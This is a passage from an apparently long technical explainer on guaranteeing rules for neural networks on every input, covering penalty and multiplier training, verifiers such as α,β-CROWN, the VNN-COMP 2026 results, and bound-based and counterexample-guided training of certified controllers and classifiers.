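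A large penalty can also make individual predictions less accurate. Goyal and colleagues trained a model to take a person's preference ranking of six types of sushi and rank another four. Its 16 yes-or-no outputs (is this sushi in that place?) must form a proper ranking, with exactly one sushi in each place. A plain network got 75.69% of the individual outputs right but almost never produced a proper ranking. With a penalty strong enough to make every ranking proper, the share of correct outputs fell to 63.16%. Goyal and colleagues attribute this drop to their training loss, (1 − λ) · loss + λ · penalty, in which a high λ leaves little weight for the data. The penalised model still got the whole ranking right for more people, 4.06% against 0.01% for the plain network.

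Flinkow and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy with the drone. Adding a loss that penalizes violations of the rule, including those found by a search, raised the network's typical prediction error by a factor of 1.8 to 6, depending on the rule and the form of the loss. It also made the network satisfy the rule far more often. But for a rule that limits how fast the output may change, one of the resulting networks satisfied the rule on every random sample, while the search still found violations for 28% of test points. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that loss-based methods give almost no formal guarantees.

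### Multipliers

A more refined approach, constrained learning, adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. Write the requirement as ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ c. In Chamon and Ribeiro's algorithm, a requirement on individual inputs has a separate weight λ_i, called a multiplier, for each training point. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η · [ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) − c])

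where η is a small step size. The multiplier grows while the model breaks the rule at point i and shrinks towards zero while the model obeys it. This removes the need to choose λ by hand, but the updates still use only the training points. The network in the worked example, with all multipliers at zero, is a perfect solution to the constrained problem on its four points.

The guarantee for constrained learning is statistical. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that, for a constant C, it is enough to have

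N ≥ C · (D + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples, where D measures the flexibility of the family of models. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the best model that satisfies the constraints on the sample has two properties. Requirements on averages hold to within ε, and requirements on individual inputs hold on a set with probability at least 1 − ε. Halving ε takes four times as much data, and no finite amount of data brings it to zero.

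One test of the algorithm used census data to train a network that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. The prediction should stay the same if the person's recorded gender changes. An unconstrained network changed its prediction for about 8% of the test set. The constrained network kept the same prediction for more than 99% of it, which is a large improvement but not a guarantee for everyone.

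Later work has improved the algorithms and the theory without removing this exception. *AL-CoLe* (2025) adds a further penalty term to stabilise the multipliers, and its theorem limits the average violation, up to a sampling error and with high probability. In the monotonicity test by Wiedemann and colleagues, ordinary multipliers produced a network with no detected violations in 2 of 100 runs, the same as the fixed penalty. Adding a similar penalty term to the multipliers raised this to 73. Their own method succeeded in all 100 runs, but they note that it doesn't formally certify the points off the grid.

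Boero and colleagues also point out that when a model has to meet several requirements only on average, it may break a different one in each region. All the averages can then be acceptable even though no region meets every requirement.

Their theory for individual inputs includes an example of how slow learning can be. The task is to choose the number θ closest to 1 that satisfies θ ≤ x for every x that can occur, where x is random between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the right answer is θ = 0. A learner who sees only samples chooses the smallest one, which breaks the rule for every x below it. If x is spread evenly, the smallest of N samples is about 1/N. But if values near zero are extremely rare, it can shrink as slowly as 1/log N. In that case, θ is about 0.07 after a million samples and still about 0.04 after a trillion.

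This example is difficult because the answer depends on a region the data almost never reach. Boero and colleagues restore a predictable learning rate by capping the multipliers. They prove that a cap is equivalent to letting the model break the constraint at a fixed penalty rate. This tends to relax the constraint at a small number of points, so a user who needs a hard constraint loses the guarantee that it holds on every input.

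### Scenario sampling

Control engineers use a related technique, the scenario approach. They draw random situations, require the constraint to hold in each, and solve the resulting finite problem. If the problem is convex, with d quantities to choose, its solution depends on at most d of the samples. The others act much like new tests, even though the solver has used them, so the approach can give a guarantee without a separate test set.

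The guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, the solution's probability of violating the constraint is at most a chosen limit, whatever the distribution of situations. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) warns that the permitted violations may be rare but critical, which some safety applications can't accept.

Neural networks aren't convex in their weights, so the approach has to be adapted. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies it to networks that control a randomly disturbed system and certify its safety. The method first trains the networks normally, then adjusts some of their parameters by solving a linear programme over sampled states. The paper also develops a method that proves the conditions hold across whole regions of states. Scenario sampling works on larger systems, but its theorem does not rule out a small set of states that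 break the conditions.

### How often do penalty-trained models break the rule?

These arguments show that violations are possible, but not how common they are. Goyal and colleagues measured their frequency when testing their solver-based training methods, SaDe for linear models and DeepSaDe for neural networks. The SaDe experiments covered household expenses, loans and music genres. The DeepSaDe experiments repeated these and added the sushi rankings and a task with four images of handwritten digits, in which the predicted digits must add up to more than 10.

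For comparison, the researchers trained models with penalties on every task except the digits, where they found no suitable penalty method and used a plain network. On loans and music they used two published penalties. Semantic-based regularisation turns a logical rule into a degree of truth between 0 and 1, while semantic loss uses the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule. For expenses they penalised the average amount by which predictions exceeded the limits. They chose λ to minimise violations on separate validation data, which made the comparison fair to the penalties.

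Goyal and colleagues summarise their search for nearby counterexamples in a single number, the adversity index:

adversity index = share of data points with a counterexample within distance δ

Distance is the largest change in any rescaled feature. If three data points all receive acceptable predictions but one has a counterexample within δ, the index is 1/3. The search covers only nearby inputs, to exclude counterexamples that resemble nothing in the data. The SaDe experiments used the solver Z3 to search around the training points. The DeepSaDe experiments used Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks, to search around all the data. Marabou couldn't handle the rules for digits and sushi, so those tasks have no index.

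| Task and model | Predictions that obey the rule | Counterexample within 0.01 | Counterexample within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses, linear, penalty | not reported | 5.6% of points | 77.5% |
| Expenses, network, penalty | 93.5% | not reported | 97% |
| Music, linear, semantic-based regularisation | not reported | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| Music, linear, semantic loss | not reported | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Music, network, semantic-based regularisation | 99.97% | not reported | 29% |
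| Music, network, semantic loss | 99.97% | not reported | 42% |
| Loans, linear, either penalty | not reported | 0 | 0 |
| Loans, network, either penalty | 100% | not reported | 0.2% |
| Digits, network, no penalty | 88% | not measured | not measured |
| Sushi, network, semantic loss | 100% | not measured | not measured |

A network's compliance at the data points can be misleading. The expense network obeyed the rules on 93.5% of predictions, yet 97% of points had a counterexample within a radius of 0.1. At least nine in ten households therefore had both an acceptable prediction and a counterexample nearby. The radius was small compared with the average distance of 0.75 between two households in Goyal and colleagues' data.

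The index has weaknesses too. It grows with δ, as it does for the linear expense models, and the search can change all the features independently, so some counterexamples may describe households that couldn't exist. The index also leaves out most of the box, so an index of zero doesn't prove that a model satisfies the rule. An index of 97% doesn't mean that 97% of future households will get a forbidden prediction.

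On the loan data, by contrast, the linear models have no counterexamples and the networks have very few. A plausible reason is that the loan data mostly agree with the rule, whereas most households in the expense data break theirs, so a penalty on expenses conflicts with most of the examples. But Goyal and colleagues state that it is unknown when these penalties produce a model that obeys the rule. A user who trains with a penalty can't tell in advance whether the model will obey the rule, and has to check it after training.

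## How can a trained model be checked on every input?

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, an input domain and a rule, and looks for a counterexample. A conditional rule on a box fails exactly when

some x in the box satisfies P, but f_w(x) does not satisfy C

Finding an x in the box that violates the rule refutes it, and showing that no such x exists proves the rule for the whole box. Unlike random testing, a verifier uses the network's weights. Because the weights completely determine the network's formula, the verifier can calculate limits on the output over a whole region without evaluating the network at single points.

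A verifier is sound if it never declares a false rule proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true rule. Either property is easy to get alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a verifier called PyRAT that is designed to be both on ReLU networks. The limits it calculates always contain the true outputs, and it reaches a yes or a no if it has enough time, though that can be very long.

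### Interval bound propagation

The simplest sound method carries limits through the network layer by layer. Suppose each input x_j of a neuron lies between l_j and u_j, and the neuron computes z = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

lower limit of z = b + Σ max(w_j, 0)·l_j + Σ min(w_j, 0)·u_j

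upper limit of z = b + Σ max(w_j, 0)·u_j + Σ min(w_j, 0)·l_j

ReLU never falls as its input rises, so if z lies between ℓ and u, then ReLU(z) lies between max(0, ℓ) and max(0, u). These are the input limits for the next layer. The program repeats the calculation until it reaches the output. If the output limits satisfy the rule, the proof is complete.

Take the small network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from 0 to 1

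and the rule y ≤ 0.8. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The input of the other neuron, x − 0.5, lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The lower limit of y is therefore 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the upper limit is 1 − 0 = 1. This doesn't prove the rule.

Yet the rule is true, because the output equals x up to x = 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that, so its range is 0 to 0.5. The calculated limit of 1 combines ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, with ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5. Intervals keep separate limits for each neuron, so they don't capture that both neurons have the same input. The method is sound but not complete, and in deep networks the error tends to grow with each layer.

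### Linear bounds

A tighter method keeps x in the formula. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how their verifier α,β-CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z can only be positive or only be negative, ReLU is already a straight line on that range. If z can have either sign, with ℓ < 0 < u, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1

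The upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph. In the example, ReLU(x) = x because x is never negative. The other ReLU has a minus sign in front, so an upper limit on y requires its lower line:

y ≤ x − α·(x − 0.5)

With α = 0 the right-hand side is x, which gives the same useless limit of 1. With α = 1 the x's cancel and leave y ≤ 0.5, which proves the rule in one step. Any α of 0.4 or more is enough to prove it. The chord gives the lower limit, y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0, so with α = 1 the linear bounds recover the true range exactly.

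In a larger network, the program works backwards from the output. To get an upper limit, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if it is negative. This produces a single linear function of the inputs that lies above the network's output everywhere in the box. The function is largest at a corner of the box, which the program can find from the signs of the coefficients. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation in this pass to that of computing a gradient. The program also needs ℓ and u for each inner neuron, which it can get by applying the same procedure to that neuron first.

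The verifier adjusts the α values by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can prevent a proof but can't produce an incorrect one.

The same approach works for other operations that can be bounded above and below by lines or planes, including sine, the sigmoid and multiplication. A verifier can therefore check rules about a system's behavior over time by treating the controller, the equation of motion and the certificate as one large formula. It can then bound, for example, the change in a Lyapunov function from one step to the next.

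### Branch and bound

When the bounds on a box settle nothing, a verifier can split the box and try again on the pieces. Bounds on a smaller box are usually tighter. In the example, plain intervals succeed after two splits:

| Piece | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Upper limit of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 |

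All three limits are below 0.8, and the pieces cover the whole domain, so the rule holds for every x from 0 to 1.

The number of pieces needed depends on the gap between the rule's limit and the model's largest output. On any piece from a to b in the right half of the domain, the interval limit is b − (a − 0.5), which is 0.5 plus the width of the piece. The rule y ≤ 0.6 therefore needs pieces no wider than 0.1. The rule y ≤ 0.5 is also true, but intervals can never prove it, because every piece has some width and so its interval limit is above 0.5.

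When a model has several inputs, the verifier must also choose which one to split. Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose. One splits the longest side of the box, and the other splits the input with the largest product of side length and coefficient in the linear bound. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once, which is a large part of why the method is fast.

A verifier can also split on a neuron, with one case where the ReLU's input is at most zero and another where it is at least zero. Once every ReLU has a fixed case, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds its exact maximum. In the example, splitting on x − 0.5 leaves y = x for x ≤ 0.5 and y = 0.5 for x ≥ 0.5, which proves even the rule y ≤ 0.5. The number of cases is finite, so this version is complete for ReLU networks and linear rules. But n ReLUs can produce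 up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu aircraft network.

Many rules contain an "or". The rule "if P, then C" is equivalent to "not P, or C", so the verifier can verify a piece by proving either part. This also lets it handle conditions that don't describe a box, such as "the state lies within distance 1 of the target". It searches a box that surrounds the region and proves that each input either is more than 1 away from the target or satisfies C.

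α,β-CROWN first uses gradients to move a large batch of trial inputs towards a violation of the rule. If none of them violates it, the tool computes linear bounds over the whole box, and it starts splitting only if those bounds are inconclusive. While it splits, it keeps searching the pieces for counterexamples.

### Exact encodings

Another approach is to write the network and the negated rule as a set of logical and numerical conditions and give it to a general solver. For an SMT solver, each neuron y = ReLU(z) becomes

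(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)

In the example, the solver receives two such conditions, one for each neuron, together with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the formula for y and the negated rule y > 0.8. If it finds values that satisfy all of these conditions, the value of x is a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the rule holds for every x between 0 and 1.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) translates any ReLU network into such a formula, layer by layer, in time polynomial in the size of the network. It also proves that an algorithm can decide whether each formula of this kind is true, including formulas that compare two runs of a network or two different networks. So, given enough time, a computer can always determine whether a ReLU network satisfies a linear rule on every input.

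A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, needs a different encoding. It gives each ReLU a switch s that is 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M·s, y ≤ z + M·(1 − s)

M is a constant at least as large as the absolute value of any z that can occur. When s = 1, the inequalities force y = z, and when s = 0, they force y = 0 and z ≤ 0. Bound propagation can be used to compute a suitable M, and α,β-CROWN combines it with this encoding on smaller networks.

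General solvers struggle with these encodings because they may have to try both cases of every ReLU. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple problems about two ACAS Xu networks. Each problem was to determine whether one output could reach a certain value. With a limit of four hours per problem, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three. Their own program solved all eight, in at most 93 seconds each.

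Their program extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and allows the two to be mismatched while it looks for a solution. It repairs mismatches as it goes and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. Even so, proving property 1, a limit on one score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, took an average of 2.7 hours per network for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the remaining four.

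### Why the exact problem is hard

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear rule is in NP, because once we specify which ReLUs are active, linear programming can quickly check whether a counterexample exists with those ReLUs active. The problem is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it, which nobody has found, would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

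The proof turns a Boolean formula into a network. Take n statements that can be true or false, and m clauses such as "A or not B or C". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true, a standard NP-complete problem called 3SAT. Give the network one input x_i between 0 and 1 for each statement, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, add the neuron

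ReLU(1 − x_A − (1 − x_B) − x_C)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron returns 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false.

The inputs could also be fractions, which stand for neither true nor false. To exclude them, add two neurons for each input, ReLU(x_i − ½) + ReLU(½ − x_i). Their sum is the distance of x_i from ½, and it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The output is

y = (sum of these distances) − (sum of the clause neurons)

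It can never exceed n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So a counterexample to the rule "y < n/2 on the whole box" is exactly a choice of true and false that satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast, sound and complete on all ReLU networks would also solve 3SAT quickly. (*Reluplex* contains a similar proof, but the expression it prints for excluding fractions also allows x = ½.)

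This network has a single hidden layer of 2n + m neurons and one output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is already hard for networks of that shape. According to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), it remains hard when each neuron has at most two inputs with nonzero weights.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to check. The annual verification contest includes 100 networks built from random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 statements each. The organisers know the right answers, so they use these networks to expose bugs. In 2026, four verifiers solved all 100.

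### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues tested thirteen verifiers in the VNN-COMP 2026 contest, on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore improves a verifier's score on average only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. The organisers rescale the points so that the best verifier on each set of tasks gets 100. The main track had 24 sets, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

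The table shows the four leading verifiers and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. The ACAS Xu and cersyve columns give the number of rules proved and the number refuted.

| Verifier | Total score | ACAS Xu (186 tasks) | cersyve (12 tasks) | VGG-16 image network (18 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 139 and 47 | 6 and 6 | 18 proved |
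| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 139 and 47 | 6 and 6 | 16 proved |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 139 and 47 | 5 and 6 | 15 proved |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 139 and 44 | 6 and 6 | 15 proved |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 54 and 38 | 0 and 6 | none |

α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and gave correct answers to 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck came close behind. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

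Three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task, and α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for most of them. The tasks include property 7, on which Katz and colleagues' program timed out in 2017. Some of the progress comes from graphics processors, which the 2017 program didn't use.

The cersyve tasks are closer to the full problem of checking a domain constraint. Each one concerns a safety certificate for a controlled system. The verifier must prove, over a whole bounded state space, that every state the certificate accepts is safe and that the system never leaves the accepted states. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all twelve tasks, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. SuperSimple, which does not use splitting, found all six counterexamples but none of the proofs, so the proofs on these tasks depended on splitting.

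A verifier can score well in the competition without being sound. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample and accept the violation only if it breaks the rule. A false "proved" is therefore penalised only if some competitor finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, estimates the output range from samples and numerical optimisation, and its developer calls the resulting proofs "high-confidence but unsound". It still got credit for 115 proofs on ACAS Xu, with no penalties.

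Another verifier, ACT, got credit for proving all 200 properties of a set of image transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody can tell from the scores whether ACT's 77 additional proofs are correct, because the set's designers had removed the cases in which a standard attack finds a counterexample. To catch incorrect proofs, the contest now includes tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT got eight penalties on these tasks and α,β-CROWN got one. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

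### Large networks and small regions

VGG-16, the image network in the table, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and the cersyve networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Verifiers can still prove properties of VGG-16 because those properties cover only small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel.

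The compute needed for one pass of bound propagation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network, so 138 million parameters are manageable. The number of passes is the greater problem. When the inputs can change only slightly, most ReLUs stay active or stay inactive throughout the region, so the network is almost linear there and one pass may be enough. Over a whole input domain, many ReLUs can take either state, so the bounds are loose and the verifier has to split the problem into cases, each of which needs its own pass.

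The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does with a grid of test points. Cutting each of five inputs into 16 parts gives about a million boxes, which is practical, but cutting each of VGG-16's inputs in half would give 2^150,528 boxes. A verifier rarely needs to split every input, but no known method avoids this growth in general.

In Katz and colleagues' robustness tests at one input of an ACAS Xu network, larger regions took longer to verify. Their program took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in each feature alters the advice, 22 minutes for changes of up to 0.05, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

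A proof can be hard even when the region is small. One set of contest tasks uses traffic-sign recognition networks with most of their weights rounded to +1 or −1. The verifiers found counterexamples for up to 36 of the set's 45 properties but proved none. For another set, a researcher ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, and 5% were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

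The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how it computes its function. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs can be either active or inactive. The rewritten network satisfies the same constraints, but this is harder to prove. This suggests that training could make proofs easier by favouring weights that give tight bounds.

### When the proof fails

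A failed proof leaves the user with either a counterexample or no answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, without trusting the verifier, although rounding errors can matter if the output is very close to the limit. In the 2026 contest, four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Each counterexample gives the designers a specific pair of situations to examine. They may then retrain the network or, as with property 2, conclude that the rule was too strict.

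When α,β-CROWN reaches its time limit, it returns "unknown". The network may obey the rule everywhere or break it at an input that the search missed. More time may help, but a user can't tell in advance how much would be enough.

A verifier's partial results can still be useful. Every bound from a sound verifier remains valid, so the intervals in the small example prove y ≤ 1 even though they don't prove y ≤ 0.8. The results also still hold for each piece the verifier has settled. A lender whose rule is proved on all but a few boxes could let the model decide inside the proved region and send every other application to a human.

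## Can training use whole regions or counterexamples in place of data points?

A penalty can't guarantee a constraint because it tests the model only at individual inputs. A verifier can bound the output over a whole region, but it normally runs after training. Some methods include the verifier's bounds in the loss, so that training lowers the worst case over each region. Others still train on individual points but add every counterexample a search finds, and stop only when a verifier proves that none remain.

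### A loss built from worst-case bounds

Suppose the rule is f_w(x) ≤ u for every x in the input domain. Cut the domain into boxes q_1, …, q_k that together cover it. For each box, interval bound propagation calculates an upper limit U(q_i, w) that the output can't exceed anywhere in the box. The bound-based loss adds up the excesses:

B(w) = Σ max(0, U(q_i, w) − u)

The limits depend on the weights through sums, products and maxima, so we can differentiate B like an ordinary loss and lower it by gradient descent.

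If B(w) = 0, then U(q_i, w) ≤ u for every box. Every input lies in some box, so the rule holds on the whole domain, and no separate proof is needed after training. If B is positive, however small, at least one box remains unproved, and the model may or may not break the rule there.

The penalty's gradient was zero for the handmade network with a hidden bump, so gradient descent would not change the network. Interval bound propagation over the undivided domain gives an upper limit of 12.5 for the network's output. With u = 1, B is 11.5 and its gradient isn't zero, so training on B would start to flatten the bump.

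### The cost of loose bounds

Training on bounds can also make a model worse than the rule requires. Take the small network from the discussion of verifiers, with an adjustable factor c:

y = c·[ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)], with x from 0 to 1 and the rule y ≤ 0.8

The largest output is 0.5c, so the rule permits any c up to 1.6. But the interval limit over the undivided domain is c, so B reaches zero only for c ≤ 0.8. With the pieces [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1], the limits are 0.5c, 0.75c and 0.75c, so c can be as large as 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07. Ten pieces of width 0.1 raise this to about 1.33.

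Suppose c = 1.5 fits the data best. The output then levels off at 0.75 and satisfies the rule. A model with B = 0 on the undivided domain must predict 0.4 instead of 0.75, and dividing the domain into three pieces raises that to at most 0.53. Since the best fit already satisfies the rule, all of the lost accuracy comes from the error in the bounds.

A user could instead minimise squared error + λ·B on the undivided domain. If all the data lie at x ≥ 0.5, the squared error is (0.5c − 0.75)², and the best c is 1.5 − 2λ until c reaches 0.8 at λ = 0.35. With λ = 0.1, training ends at c = 1.3. The largest output is then 0.65, so the model obeys the rule, although B is still 0.5. Linear bounds would prove the rule for this model immediately. So a loose bound with a small weight can guide training, and a stronger verifier can prove the rule afterwards. Most work on image classifiers takes this approach.

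### Certificates for systems with random disturbances

For safety certificates, zero is a more realistic target, because there are no labels to fit. Any function that satisfies the conditions will do. *Training with Hard Constraints* (February 2026), whose sampling method came up earlier, also trains certificates on bounds. Its systems move partly at random, and they should reach a goal without first entering an unsafe set. The certificate is a network V with four properties:

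V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state
V(x) ≥ β for every unsafe state
the expected rate of change of V is negative in every state outside the goal and the unsafe set

V starts at 1 or lower and falls on average, so the probability that it ever reaches β is at most 1/β. The system therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95% when β = 20.

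The loss has one part for each condition, summed over the cells where that condition applies. The last condition involves first and second derivatives of V. These derivatives can be written as another network with the same weights, so interval bound propagation can bound them too. The paper proves that if the total loss is zero with β = 1/(1 − p), then V is a valid certificate and the system succeeds with probability at least p. The proof applies the argument given above for B to four inequalities.

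A companion theorem shows that if some weights satisfy all four conditions strictly, the loss at those weights tends to zero as the cells shrink. So a fine enough partition will not reject a good certificate, but gradient descent may still fail to find one.

In practice the algorithm starts from a roughly trained network. At regular intervals it splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions with room to spare. It stops when the loss is zero or the time runs out. The researchers tested how this scales on geometric Brownian motion, a random process whose noise grows with the state, because they could add state variables without changing its structure:

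| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method, which trains on sampled states and checks the certificate afterwards, needed 92,911 cells for the version with two variables and ran out of memory with three. Training on bounds evidently produces certificates that are easier to prove. On a pendulum, though, it took three times as long as the earlier method, even though it used a fifth as many cells. Adding the fifth variable multiplied the running time by 27. The paper's sampling method handled ten variables in 94 seconds, but its guarantee may fail on about 0.013% of states.

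The same loss can train a controller along with its certificate, since the controller affects only the fourth condition. This produced controllers for four systems, each with a proof of at least 95% success, and none failed in simulation. The hardest system was a model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, which had to pass from near-hover to forward flight. With three state variables, it took 23 hours and 167,411 cells.

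### Training on counterexamples

The alternative, counterexample-guided training, needs no partition during training. After an ordinary round of training, a program searches the domain for counterexamples. It can use a verifier or an "attack", which needs less compute and follows the gradient from many starting points towards a violation. The program adds the counterexamples to the training set and trains the model again with a loss on the violation at those points. When the search finds none, a sound verifier checks the whole domain. The loop ends if the verifier proves the rule and continues if it finds a counterexample.

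Only that last check proves that the model satisfies the constraint on every input, because the added points are still a finite list. If we add x = 0.7 to the four training points of the bump network, retraining has to remove the old bump, but a new bump between 0.75 and 0.95 would fit all five points equally well.

The loop may also never end. Suppose the model is a constant, f(x) = θ, the rule is f(x) ≤ x for every x from 0 to 1, and the goal is to make θ as large as possible. The right answer is θ = 0. The learner starts at θ = 1, and the verifier returns x = ½. The learner lowers θ to ½, the verifier returns ¼, the learner lowers θ to ¼, and so on. Every point returned is a true counterexample, but in exact arithmetic θ never reaches 0. If the verifier had returned the worst counterexample, x = 0, the loop would have ended after one round.

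A margin and a bound on the slope together rule out such endless sequences. Suppose each retraining brings the output at every stored counterexample at least 0.1 below the limit, and the slope never exceeds 10. Then no new counterexample can lie within 0.01 of a stored one, so an interval from 0 to 1 has room for at most 100 of them. With 13 features, the same argument allows up to 100^13 rounds, so it is of little practical use. It also assumes that retraining always succeeds, but a network may not be flexible enough to fit the data and meet the margin at every stored point.

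Results can look better than they are if no verifier checks the trained network. After Flinkow and colleagues trained on points found by an attack, the attack failed to break the drone's pitch-down rule at 98% of test points, up from 34%. For the digit recogniser, the share of images that withstood the attack rose to 92%, while accuracy fell by just over two percentage points. Both networks still had known counterexamples, and a better attack might have found more.

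### Controllers with Lyapunov proofs

In their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues recommend both approaches for controllers that need a Lyapunov function, the energy-like function V that proves a system settles at its target. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used the counterexample loop but added a stage before it because they wanted a controller with a large region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target.

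The opening stage trains V to approximate

V(x) = tanh(a · ∫ (distance from the target at time t)^p dt)

where a and p are positive constants and the integral follows the system's path from x. If the system settles quickly, V is near 0. If it never settles, the integral is infinite and V is 1. So V marks the edge of the region of attraction as well as the way down to the target. Half of the training states come from inside the current estimate of this region and half from places where V is near 1. Random sampling would rarely hit the region: for a cart that balances a pole, it fills less than 1% of the final training box. The box itself grows during training to take in the simulated paths that converge.

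The counterexample loop then looks for states where V fails to fall and retrains the network there, with an extra term that stops V from changing shape too much. Finally, α,β-CROWN tries to prove two statements for some levels c_1 < c_2:

dV/dt < 0 for every state in the box with c_1 ≤ V(x) ≤ c_2

where V(x) ≤ c_2 on the edge of the box, the motion points inwards

Together they imply that a system that starts with V ≤ c_2 reaches the smaller set V ≤ c_1 in finite time and stays there. The proof doesn't show convergence to the target itself, because this design can't avoid small violations near it. When the verifier finds a counterexample near either level, it narrows the band and keeps the pieces it has already proved. A lender can't narrow the domain this way, because the loan rule fixes it in advance.

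| System | State variables | Region compared with best earlier method | Strongest check passed | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six two-dimensional settings | 2 | 2.3 to 6 times larger | proof | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 330 times larger | proof | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 150,000 times larger | attack found no counterexample | 58 hours, for a weaker property |
| Quadrotor in space | 12 | no earlier result | simulation | none |

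The comparison of regions is rough because the earlier methods work in discrete time steps. The solver dReal, which is often used for such proofs, took between two minutes and eleven hours on the two-dimensional settings. The weaker property for the planar quadrotor is that the system never leaves the set V ≤ 0.2 once inside it.

The researchers also tested the stages separately on the cart and the planar quadrotor. With the counterexample loop alone, no run produced a controller that passed even the simulation test, because early counterexamples were too hard to remove and piled up. With the opening stage alone, every controller passed in simulation, but an attack always found violations of the Lyapunov condition. Only the full procedure produced a provable controller for the cart. The loop worked less well for a drone with twelve state variables. Longer attacks often found new counterexamples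 even after extended training, although all of the more than one million simulated flights converged. Both results can be true because the flights test whether the drone reaches its target, while the counterexamples are states where V fails to fall. But without a valid V, there is no proof that flights outside the simulations would also converge.

### Certified training of image classifiers

Researchers have tested region-based training most thoroughly on image classifiers. An image has too many features for a partition of the whole domain, so certified training uses a small box around each training image, in which every colour value may change by at most ε. Within this box, the worst-case loss lies between two quantities that a computer can calculate:

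adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

The adversarial loss is the loss at the worst image that an attack finds. The verified loss uses the lowest score that interval bounds allow for the correct class and the highest score they allow for every other class, even if no single image produces all of these scores.

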